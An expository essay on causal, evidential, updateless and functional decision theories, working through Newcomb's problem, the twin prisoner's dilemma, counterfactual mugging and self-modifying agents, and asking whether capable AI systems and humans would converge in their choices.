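# Decision theories that differ between a powerful AI and humans, and the behaviour that follows

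## What are causal, evidential and updateless reasoning, and where do they disagree?

A decision theory is a rule that turns an agent's beliefs and goals into a choice. Under most of the rules that philosophers and economists take seriously, the agent maximises expected utility, which means it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in which this procedure conflicted with a principle that looked just as secure. The principle was that an agent should never choose an option that leaves it worse off whatever the state of the world. Attempts to deal with the conflict produced two rival theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Updateless decision theory (UDT)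 emerged in 2009 from discussions on the online forum LessWrong about how an artificial agent ought to choose.

Causal, evidential and updateless reasoners can have the same goals and information and still choose differently when someone else predicts their choice or reasons as they do. Such conditions are uncommon in everyday transactions, but they are much easier to imagine between an AI system and people who hold a copy of its code.

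### How each theory scores an option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who argues himself out of studying. He reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. The argument fails because studying changes the probability of passing. An agent therefore needs the probability of each outcome *if* he takes a given option, and the theories differ in how they interpret that "if".

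Write a for an act, o for an outcome, U(o) for the outcome's value and x for everything the agent has observed so far. An evidential reasoner reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability and picks the act with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. In words: suppose you learned that you had done a. How well would you then expect things to go?

Evidence and influence can come apart, however. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads again, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. A causal reasoner wants only influence to count. She uses the probability of the outcome under an intervention on the act, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(a):

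Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

To compute this, she takes her picture of the world, sets her act to a, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. CDT has other formulations, such as David Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her act. These formulations lead to the same choice in most cases, including the ones below.

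Both formulas contain x. The agent first takes in what she has seen and then judges her acts by her current beliefs, which makes her *updateful*. An updateless reasoner evaluates something larger than an act: a *policy*, written π, which is a complete plan that says what to do after each possible observation. She scores policies by a fixed set of earlier beliefs, her *prior* P₀:

Σ P₀(o if π) · U(o)

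Once she has found the best policy, she does what it prescribes for her observation, x. She uses the observation only to look up that action, not to calculate which policy is best.

The theory does not yet fully explain the "if" in that last formula. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory, treats the agent as a subroutine of other programs, including the physical universe. The agent must work out how those programs would run if it returned one output rather than another. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not specify how it works. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalises the scheme. A function M gives the probability M(f, E) that the programs would have the execution histories E if the agent implemented the input-output mapping f, and the agent chooses the mapping that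 maximises Σ M(f, E) · U(E). Dai's first version instead optimised the output for one input at a time, and the difference matters when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2 and win only by naming different letters. A search over whole mappings finds "A on 1, B on 2", while a copy that considers only its own label has no basis for choosing a letter.

### Newcomb's problem

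An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for both choices.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
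|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential reasoner, the choice is evidence about the forecast. One box is worth q × $1,000,000. Both boxes are worth (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box wins when

(2q − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

that is, when q exceeds 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time leaves her indifferent, and anything better settles the matter, because the prize is a thousand times the sure money. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor with 99% accuracy, which makes one box worth $990,000 and both boxes $11,000. (EDT needs one proviso here. An agent already certain that she will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, since the event has probability zero.)

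A causal reasoner starts from some probability p that the million is there. Her act cannot change p, because the predictor has already acted. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more at every p, so she does so however accurate the predictor is, even at 100%. The updateless reasoner has nothing to observe before she chooses, so her policy is just an act, but she treats the predictor's model of her as also computing her decision. Her calculation therefore resembles the evidential one, and she takes one box.

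One-boxers argue that people who take one box get rich. They also object to the probability used in the causal calculation. A causal reasoner who expects to take both boxes, and knows the predictor is 99% accurate, will put the probability that the opaque box holds the million at about 1%. She then calculates the expected value of one-boxing as $10,000, although 99 in 100 people who one-box find the million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Whatever the opaque box holds, the one-boxer gives up $1,000, and this would be true even if the predictor were perfect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though the act itself is not rational.

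Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the game is unfair. The predictor responds to which boxes an agent will take, not to her reasoning, so anyone can win by predictably taking one. This answers the charge of unfairness but not the causal argument. Causal theorists never claimed that two-boxers end up richer, only that each of them would have been $1,000 poorer had she taken only one box. The dispute is over which comparison should guide a choice, and more information about the boxes or the predictor's record does not resolve it.

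### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the problem doesn't need a predictor, because a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike has the same structure. Two such twins, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets +2.

The causal reasoner assigns a probability p to her twin cooperating and holds it fixed whichever move she considers. Cooperation is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and defection is worth 2p, which is always more, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and both get nothing. The evidential reasoner instead uses the probability r that her twin's choice matches hers, which makes cooperation worth r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 and defection worth 2(1 − r). With an exact twin, r = 1, so cooperation is worth 1 and defection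 0, and she cooperates. The updateless reasoner also cooperates, because she reasons that a single algorithm determines both moves.

With a looser resemblance the evidential reasoner cooperates only if r is above 75%, a far stiffer condition than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. The two thresholds come from one inequality. Let c be what the cooperative move costs the agent and B what she gains when the other party makes its favourable move. An agent who counts the correlation makes the cooperative move when

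q > ½ + c / 2B

where q is the accuracy of the match or the prediction. In Newcomb's problem c is $1,000 and B is $1,000,000. In the twin dilemma c is 1 and B is only 2. Raise the stakes as Yudkowsky and Soares do, to $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, and $1,001,000 or nothing for a mismatch, and the threshold drops back to 50.05%.

These cases therefore do not require perfect copies or perfect predictors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers match the move they predict, then at the payoffs above an evidential agent values cooperation at 0.8 and defection at 0.2, so it cooperates. A causal agent defects regardless.

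### When the agent has already seen the outcome

UDT has agreed with EDT so far, but the two diverge when the agent learns something before she acts. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 if she sees both boxes full. An evidential reasoner who sees both boxes full takes both, because she already knows the million is there and taking the extra $1,000 can only be good news. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the million out. Yudkowsky and Soares note the odd result that an EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded. An updateless reasoner follows the policy with the highest expected payoff, as judged before she saw the boxes. Against a 99% accurate predictor, "leave the $1,000 if both are full" is worth about $990,000 and "take both" about $11,000, so she leaves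 the $1,000.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a starker case. Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays her $10,000 if she would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails. The agent had never heard of the game before now, and it will not be repeated.

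Both kinds of updateful reasoner refuse. For the causal reasoner, paying causes the loss of $100 and nothing else. For the evidential reasoner, paying is no longer evidence of anything that could help her, since she already knows how the coin fell: paying is worth −$100, refusing $0. The updateless reasoner goes back to the prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely, and scores the policy of paying at

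½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing earns nothing, so she pays. If Omega is fallible, the inequality from the twin dilemma also applies here, with c = $100 and B = $10,000, and paying is still the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents would also see the value of agreeing if they were offered the deal before the toss. After the toss they abandon that policy, even though what they want has not changed. Defenders of UDT regard this as the flaw that the theory fixes. But an updateless agent sometimes knowingly accepts a certain loss for the sake of a branch that she knows did not happen. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, defends the common verdict that one should take both transparent boxes. It argues that taking both guarantees $1,000 more,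 and that the wealth of those who leave the $1,000 behind does not make their choice rational. Nesov himself asked whether giving up the $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning".

### Where functional decision theory fits

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Her formula keeps Pearl's intervention but moves its target. With V for the value of the outcome and G for a map of what depends on what, she picks the a that maximises

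E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

When weighing an option, a causal reasoner imagines changing a bodily movement, while an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) imagines changing the result of a computation, along with everything else that reflects that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but we can't coherently suppose that they give different answers to 6288 + 1048.

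This is narrower than correlation, which is where FDT leaves EDT. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion both makes people like smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Causal and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not compute or model anybody's decision, so it would be there or not whatever the decision procedure returned. (Some versions of EDT, which give the agent more knowledge of her own motives, smoke as well.)

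Soares and Fallenstein trace UDT to two ideas: choosing policies instead of acts, and treating one's decision as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. An agent can adopt one without the other. For example, an agent who starts comparing whole policies only after she has been copied, and counts only their causal effects, still defects against her twin. FDT contains both ideas. Its formula uses x only to pick out which output to vary and does not condition on it, so an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version and pays Nesov's mugger. The formula as written varies one output at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. That version differs from UDT in little except how it interprets the "if". FDT needs a map of logical dependencies, while Dai's UDT relies on his mathematical intuition. There is no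 general method for supplying either the map or the intuition, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one for FDT perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

### Choices that show no difference

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT must agree when every correlation between the act and the rest of the world runs through the act's effects. E(V | a) and E(V | do(a)) are then equal. The student's exam meets this condition, because studying is correlated with passing by helping him pass. So do taking an umbrella on a cloudy morning and choosing a drug based on a randomised trial.

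Updateless and updateful agents agree when what an agent would do after one observation doesn't affect how well she does after another. The value of a policy π is then a sum with one term for each observation x: the prior probability P₀(x) times the expected value of the act π(x) given x. Maximising each term maximises the sum, and an updateful agent maximises each term when she updates on x and picks her best act. In Dai's example, an agent is scored on her predictions of successive draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. After a red ball is drawn, four of the remaining nine are red, so the best advance plan is to give red a probability of 4/9 on the next draw, as an updateful agent would. Counterfactual mugging violates the condition because the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

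Most of what people and machines do meets both conditions, so a long record of sensible everyday behaviour is compatible with all of the theories and cannot show which one an agent follows. Similarly, Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (online 2022) that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle whether CDT or EDT is right.

### What it would mean for reasoners to converge

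People who ask whether sufficiently capable reasoners would converge may mean different things by "converge", and evidence of one kind of convergence is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

They may mean agreement in theory, where the reasoners endorse the same rule as correct. Even so, two agents who both accept UDT can choose differently in the same situation if they start from different priors.

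Or they may mean agreement in behaviour, where the reasoners make the same choices in the situations that actually come up, whatever rule each follows. A causal and an evidential agent who only ever face choices like whether to sit an exam or buy an umbrella have converged in this sense, even though they still follow different rules.

Reasoners can also agree in their successors, meaning that they would build, or turn themselves into, the same kind of agent. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner about to be copied and set against her copy has a causal reason to rewrite herself as a cooperator first, because the change will then affect both copies. After the copying, she no longer has this reason. The agent she would build, called Son-of-CDT in the literature, takes account of predictions made after the change but ignores earlier ones, so it only partly resembles an updateless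 agent. Building it does not require her to change her mind about what is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists accept their theory's inconsistency over time and hold that it is rational.

Agreement in behaviour matters most directly to someone dealing with another agent, but it is also the easiest to misjudge, because predictors help decide which situations come up. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner hardly ever sees a full box. An observer would mostly see her take the $1,000 beside an empty box, and an updateless reasoner would do the same if the box were empty. The observer could tell them apart by how often each found the box full.

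## Does knowing more, or knowing oneself better, bring the theories into agreement?

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that causal and evidential reasoners would make the same choices if they knew their own minds well enough. They choose differently only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Eells thought introspection would supply that evidence before the agent acts, so the act would add no more. If he was right, the two could act alike without either changing its theory, and a more capable agent might well have the self-knowledge this requires.

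### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Eells's argument is easiest to follow in the smoking lesion problem with numbers added. Suppose half the population has the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Of people with the lesion, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of people without it, 10% smoke and 10% get cancer. Susan knows all this. Smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −100.

If Susan smokes, she probably has the lesion, and her risk of cancer is 73%, compared with 17% if she abstains. A simple evidential reasoner values smoking at −63 and abstaining at −17, and so abstains. A causal reasoner puts the risk at 45% whatever she does, values smoking at −35 and abstaining at −45, and so smokes. Almost everyone agrees with the causal reasoner. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) treats the judgement that Susan should smoke as universal.

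Defenders of EDT replied that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which Susan can notice. Suppose that everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does. If she feels it, her risk is 80% whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −70 and abstaining −80. If she doesn't, her risk is 10% either way, and smoking is again better by 10. The craving *screens off* the act from the lesion, meaning that once she knows whether she has the craving, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so an evidential reasoner now smokes too.

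Eells turned this reply, the tickle defence, into a general argument. He held that a common cause can influence what a rational person does only through her beliefs and desires, because it does not affect which decision rule she chooses. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Applying this to Newcomb's problem, he concluded that a rational, self-aware participant would regard her choice and the prediction as independent. An evidential reasoner would then take both boxes, so on Eells's account the two theories converge on the causal reasoner's choices.

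Neal suspects that the defence is "perhaps too clever", and that people who approve of Susan's smoking are simply reasoning causally. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, has the separate reservation that if Susan can feel the tickle, her case no longer tests one theory against the other.

### Checking a decision before acting on it

Richard Jeffrey, who had set out EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, reached a similar result in the book's second edition (1983). He asked agents to choose *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected value supposing the agent has finally decided on it. This test relies on the possibility that an agent's act differs from their decision, as when someone decides to take one box but takes both by mistake.

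Suppose a predictor foresees an agent's decisions with 99% accuracy but cannot foresee slips in carrying them out. If the agent has decided to take one box, the million is there with probability 99% whatever she then does, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. Her decision therefore fails the test. If she has decided to take both boxes, the million is there with probability 1%, so taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, and her decision passes.

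Some problems have no ratifiable option. In *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will visit. As soon as he settles on one city, the other looks safer. Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) models such decisions as a gradual process. In a simple version, the man starts with some probability x of going to Aleppo and uses x as his estimate of the probability that Death will be there. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, going to Aleppo is worth 1 − x and going to Damascus is worth x. He shifts a little towards the better city, revises his estimate of where Death is, and repeats. He always shifts away from the city he is currently more likely to visit, and he stops only at x = ½.

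In Newcomb's problem, the same process has no such balancing point, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one at every step. The agent's inclination to take one box therefore shrinks towards zero, and her confidence that the million is there shrinks with it. Against a 99% accurate predictor, she ends up taking both boxes and expecting $11,000.

All of these arguments assume that the agent can see whatever the predictor responds to before she acts. Ratifiability fails to separate the act from the prediction if the predictor can also foresee the slips.

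### What introspection leaves over

How much of the correlation would introspection have to remove? Let g be the difference that the agent's act still makes to her probability that the other party made its favourable move, after she has taken in everything she can observe about herself. With c and B as before (the cost of the cooperative move and the gain from the other party's favourable one), an evidential reasoner makes the cooperative move when

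g > c / B

In Newcomb's problem, c/B is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With a 99% accurate predictor, the gap starts at 98 points, so introspection must remove nearly all of it before the evidential reasoner takes both boxes. In the small-stakes twin dilemma, introspection only has to reduce the gap to 50 points for it to be too small to make her cooperate.

Neal calculated how much self-knowledge should reduce a person's confidence in an ordinary predictor, one who sorts people by traits such as education or medical history. In one of his examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time. A participant knows she belongs to a 20% minority whom the predictor cannot tell apart from everyone else, but she has no idea how members of that minority tend to choose. She should lower her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case to about 56%. The predictor would then still be right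 12 percentage points more often than wrong, which is more than a hundred times the margin an evidential reasoner needs to take one box.

People who examine their desires may also miss the common cause, because it could act on their decision rule instead. Robert Nozick had already considered this possibility. Ahmed calls it absurd in the smoking case, since a lesion that makes people smoke should do so even among those who have never heard that smoking is evidence of anything. Neal answers with a story in which everyone has heard this and everyone wants to smoke, and interviews find no difference in belief or desire between smokers and abstainers. The lesion could then produce the correlation only through the way people reason, and no craving would reveal it. Neal also rejects Eells's assumption that rational people all use the same rule, because the long dispute over Newcomb's problem is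 evidence that careful people use different ones.

If Susan could observe her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires, and knew that she would make no mistakes, she could work out what she was going to do. But an evidential reasoner who is certain of her act can no longer compare it with alternatives. If her self-knowledge is less than complete, she cannot predict the last steps of her reasoning. Ahmed makes this point about two prisoners who share a way of deliberating. Even if a prisoner knows her starting beliefs and her inclinations halfway through, she can find out where her deliberation will end only by deciding.

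Introspection leaves the whole correlation in place when the agent faces an exact copy in an identical situation. If she notices at noon that she is inclined to defect, her copy notices the same thing at the same time. If she changes her mind a minute later, so does the copy. The gap therefore stays at 100 points. The same is true when a predictor runs the agent's code through to its final output.

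### Knowing more about others, and being easier to predict

More information brings the theories together when the correlation comes from ignorance. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each of whom can send the other $1,000,000 (cooperate) or keep $1,000 for herself (defect). Alice knows little about similar people, so her own choice is a small piece of evidence about what Sue will do. Suppose she has watched n similar people, half of whom cooperated. Her estimate of the probability that Sue cooperates is then 1/(n + 1) higher if she cooperates than if she defects. The difference is about 9 percentage points after 10 observations and about a hundredth of a point after 10,000. An evidential Alice cooperates until n reaches roughly 1,000. Beyond that, her own choice adds too little to what she knows about the population to justify giving up $1,000, so she defects, as a causal Alice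 would.

A capable reasoner with plenty of data about strangers would therefore lose many of its evidential reasons to cooperate with them, but no amount of such data would weaken its correlation with a copy of itself.

The same capability also improves prediction. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every human reliably, because a choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. But he points out that a predictor could copy the state of an AI system on a digital computer, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and learn the system's choice in advance. He sets this case aside because his subject is how humans should choose. It is the central case for dealings between humans and AI, though, and it becomes more common as more parties can copy or read the systems they deal with. Greater capability removes Newcomb-like correlations that rest on ignorance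 and creates others that rest on accurate models. The tickle defence does not show which effect is larger.

Assuming that greater intelligence brings greater rationality does not help either, because someone would still have to show which decision theory is the rational one. The LessWrong post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* also doubts the strong form of that assumption, partly because designers can build competent systems with restricted or flawed ways of reasoning.

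### What expert opinion shows

If understanding the arguments produced agreement, the people who have studied them longest should agree. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research. The 2009 survey also collected answers from students, which the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares with faculty answers.

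| Group | One box | Two boxes | Other or undecided | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 18% | 16% | 65% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 21% | 31% | 47% | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 26% | 61% | 13% | 70% |
| Professional philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% | about 30% | 56% |

In the 2009 survey, respondents with more expertise were much less likely to be undecided and favoured two boxes by a wider margin. This could be the beginning of convergence on CDT, or it could be selection, if people who find the causal argument convincing are more likely to specialise in a field where most people accept it. There were only 31 specialists, so each accounts for about three percentage points of their result. The 2020 survey covered a broader population, so the narrower lead for two boxes among philosophers that year does not show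 that anyone changed sides.

*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. It reports a clear but not overwhelming majority for two boxes among philosophers. Other groups were more evenly split and tended to favour one box. The summary's writer thought this preference was about as strong as the philosophers' preference for two.

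A vote for one box or two is also weak evidence of which decision theory someone holds. Some people who take both boxes may believe they can outwit the predictor. Others imagine different kinds of predictor, and on Neal's analysis a causal reasoner should take one box against some of them. Still, the polls show that a sizeable minority of specialists remain unpersuaded after decades of argument. The polls are weaker evidence about reasoners who can inspect their own code, since no one surveyed could do so.

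### Three recent arguments and the assumptions they turn on

Neal tries to settle the dispute in favour of CDT by moving in small steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. He starts with a lesion that causes a craving, where nearly everyone would smoke, and then considers a lesion that affects decision rules, where he thinks the same reason to smoke applies. He then describes what he calls an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for the whole population. If most people would take one box, everyone's opaque box holds the million; otherwise, everyone's is empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, say 80% or 20%, but not which.

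A participant who considers herself typical, and who starts out thinking the two shares equally likely, treats her own choice as a sample. If she takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority is

0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

At R = 80% an evidential reasoner takes one box. But every participant faces the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual taunt that one-boxers get rich doesn't apply. Neal then argues that the standard problem, with a predictor who relies on categories, has the same kind of causal structure, only messier. Background, upbringing and temperament influence both the participant's choice and the earlier choices on which the predictor based the forecast. If the participant knew exactly how these factors influenced both, she would take both boxes, and Neal concludes that she should do so even without knowing.

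Ahmed had rejected an inference of this kind in 2014, when discussing a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock. Before the agent learns the common cause, her act is a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he regards these as two different decisions. He says that assuming only her knowledge about causes could matter to her choice would beg the question against EDT. Neal replies with an example in which Susan can pay a small sum to learn whether she has a lesion that affects her decision rule. It seems that an evidential reasoner would pay and then smoke whatever the result, although she would have abstained without the test. Neal finds this clearly irrational, though his example assumes a kind of lesion that Ahmed considers impossible. The test brings the two theories into agreement about smoking, but not about whether to buy the test.

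Neal makes an exception for nearly perfect prediction, which he thinks is possible only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On the functionalist view of consciousness that he adopts, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. With even odds, one box is better for a causal reasoner by

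½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

so causal and evidential reasoners both take one box. This agreement depends on the simulation caring about the real participant's winnings. It also depends on ignorance. By the same arithmetic, a causal reasoner takes both boxes again once her probability of being the simulation falls below 1 in 1,001. An agent capable enough to tell that it is not inside a simulation would lose its causal reason to take one box, while an evidential agent would keep its own. Knowing more would then drive the two apart.

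*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) ranks decision theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed each one on an entire population, for instance through education. Sjölander proposes *personal decision theory*, which tells each agent to maximise her own counterfactual utility, meaning what she in particular would get from each act. CDT and EDT, as he defines them, use averages over the population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, and a good result counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Under CDT everyone would smoke, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person would do what suits her, for an average of 1.

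Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal by this measure if agents' models are correct and the imposed theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because a predictor may respond to the theory itself. Personal decision theory and CDT both lead to two boxes, and EDT leads to one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. CDT gains the small prize x and loses Δ times the large prize z, so it does better on average only when

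Δ < x / z

At the usual stakes the limit is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching people EDT changes no forecasts and costs each of them $1,000. If it reads brain activity that reflects how they reason, EDT does much better. Sjölander's ranking therefore depends on whether a person's decision theory *causes* the prediction, whereas an evidential reasoner would ask only whether her act is correlated with it. Causal theorists can accept his result and still two-box, since many already grant that instilling a one-boxing disposition in advance is beneficial. His model also assumes that agents act independently of one another, so it does not cover twins.

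In Personal decision theory, Sjölander notes that causal and evidential utility are identical for a single agent with a completely correct model of herself and her circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, such a model would include the prediction, so the agent could in effect see inside the opaque box. Causal and evidential reasoners already agree on taking both boxes when they can see inside. An updateless reasoner would still leave the $1,000 behind, so complete knowledge would not bring all the theories into agreement.

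Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, start from self-knowledge, as Eells did, and reach the opposite result. Unlike standard models, which separate a learning agent from its environment, theirs describes an agent that forms hypotheses about whole universes with itself inside them, and that predicts its own actions along with its other observations. This links its beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others, so if it and another system come from the same base model, evidence about what it will do is also evidence about what the other will do. The agent chooses by conditioning on its own action, as an evidential reasoner does, and it cooperates with its twin.

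They argue that the link is not arbitrary, because their idealised agent gives a higher prior probability to simpler universes, meaning those that a shorter program can generate. Describing two similar agents together takes less code than describing two unrelated ones, so the agent expects some similarity between itself and others from the start. Introspection makes the act of Eells's agent uninformative by revealing a craving, but it makes this agent's act informative by revealing a program that others may share.

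The result also assumes that the agent should treat its choice as another event to predict and condition on. A causal reasoner could hold the same beliefs, including certainty that her twin will do whatever she does, and still defect.

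## What would each kind of agent turn itself into?

Soares and Fallenstein showed that a causal reasoner who is about to be copied has a reason to make herself a cooperator first. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a twenty-player game. Each player either adds $2,000 to every other player's winnings or adds $5,000 to her own. Each gets 19 × $2,000 = $38,000 if everyone chooses the first option, and $5,000 if everyone chooses the second. The players will be one woman and nineteen atom-by-atom copies of her, which Omega will make tonight. Omega leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If she is a causal reasoner who cares only about her own bank balance, she uses the book today to commit herself to giving, so that her copies will be committed too, and collects $38,000 tomorrow instead of $5,000.

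An AI system that can edit its own code has a more dependable way to commit itself than hypnosis. Instead of making a separate commitment for every game it might face, it can rewrite itself once to do whatever its present self would have wanted to commit to in each situation. A causal reasoner who makes this change becomes Son-of-CDT. An evidential reasoner has reason to make a similar change, because she would otherwise pay to be blindfolded in front of transparent boxes. Both would abandon their original theories, but they would become different agents.

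### Three predictors and a rewrite at 10:00

Suppose an agent can rewrite her decision procedure once, at 10:00. At noon she will play Newcomb's problem, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, against three predictors that are each right 99% of the time.

- Predictor A will scan her at 11:00 and then fill its boxes.
- Predictor B scanned her at 09:00 and has filled its boxes, which are still closed.
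- Predictor C scanned her at 09:00 and plays the transparent version of the problem. She has already looked, and both boxes are full.

| Who makes the choice at noon | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal reasoner's successor | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The evidential reasoner's successor | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| The updateless reasoner | One box | One box | One box |

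At 10:00 the causal reasoner can still influence what A will find. A successor that takes one box from A wins $990,000 on average and a successor that takes both wins $11,000, so the rewrite is worth $979,000 to her. She can't influence what is in B's boxes, so a successor that takes both gets $1,000 more. The same is true of C, where she can see that the choice is between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. Her successor therefore takes one box from A and two from each of the others. Her choice depends on the information a forecast uses rather than when the forecast is made, so if A based its 11:00 prediction on B's 09:00 scan, she would treat A like B.

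The evidential reasoner agrees about A. With B, she considers what she would learn from her own rewrite. Finding that she had become an agent who takes one box from B would be good news about what B foresaw. If the boxes stay closed until noon, she would take one box even without a rewrite. If someone will open them in front of her at 11:30, she has to bind herself before then, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that she would pay to do so. With C, she is too late because she knows the million is there. Becoming someone who leaves the $1,000 would cost her $1,000 and bring no good news.

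An updateless reasoner gains nothing from the rewrite, because she still judges her policies from the standpoint she had before the scans. From that standpoint, taking one box is the better policy with all three predictors.

These entries assume that all three agents care only about money, that the rewrite is free and certain to work, and that it can contain separate instructions for each predictor. They also assume that B and C forecast what the agent would do at noon after any rewrite. If B had forecast only what the unmodified agent would do, an evidential reasoner could have turned herself into a two-boxer at 10:00 without learning anything bad about the contents. The causal entries for B and C require the causal reasoner to be nearly certain that she is not a simulation inside one of the 09:00 scans. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a chance of more than 1 in 1,001 that she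 is one would change her mind. The updateless entry for C assumes that the agent uses a prior from before she looked, and that C is a real predictor under that prior.

Over many such mornings, including those on which C leaves the million out, the causal reasoner's successor averages $1,012,000 from the three games. The evidential reasoner's successor averages $1,991,000 and the updateless reasoner about $2,970,000. The causal reasoner can accept all these figures at 10:00 and still build the successor that earns least. B and C filled their boxes before she could rewrite anything, so she doesn't think her rewrite could close the gap.

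### What the successors still disagree about

After 10:00, each of the three follows the plan that looked best from a fixed standpoint, whatever it learns later. A predictor who scans any of them in the afternoon will find an agent that takes one box, even if the boxes are transparent. The three disagree only about connections that already existed when they changed.

Two causal reasoners split from a common original at 08:00 and will play the twin prisoner's dilemma at noon. Each can rewrite herself at 10:00, but neither can see what the other does. Neither can cause her twin to cooperate by rewriting herself as a cooperator, so each builds a successor that defects. Two evidential reasoners in the same position would cooperate, because each regards her own decision as evidence of the other's. Oesterheld likewise says that causal reasoners' commitments don't extend to copies made from an earlier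 version of them, or to agents in distant parts of the universe.

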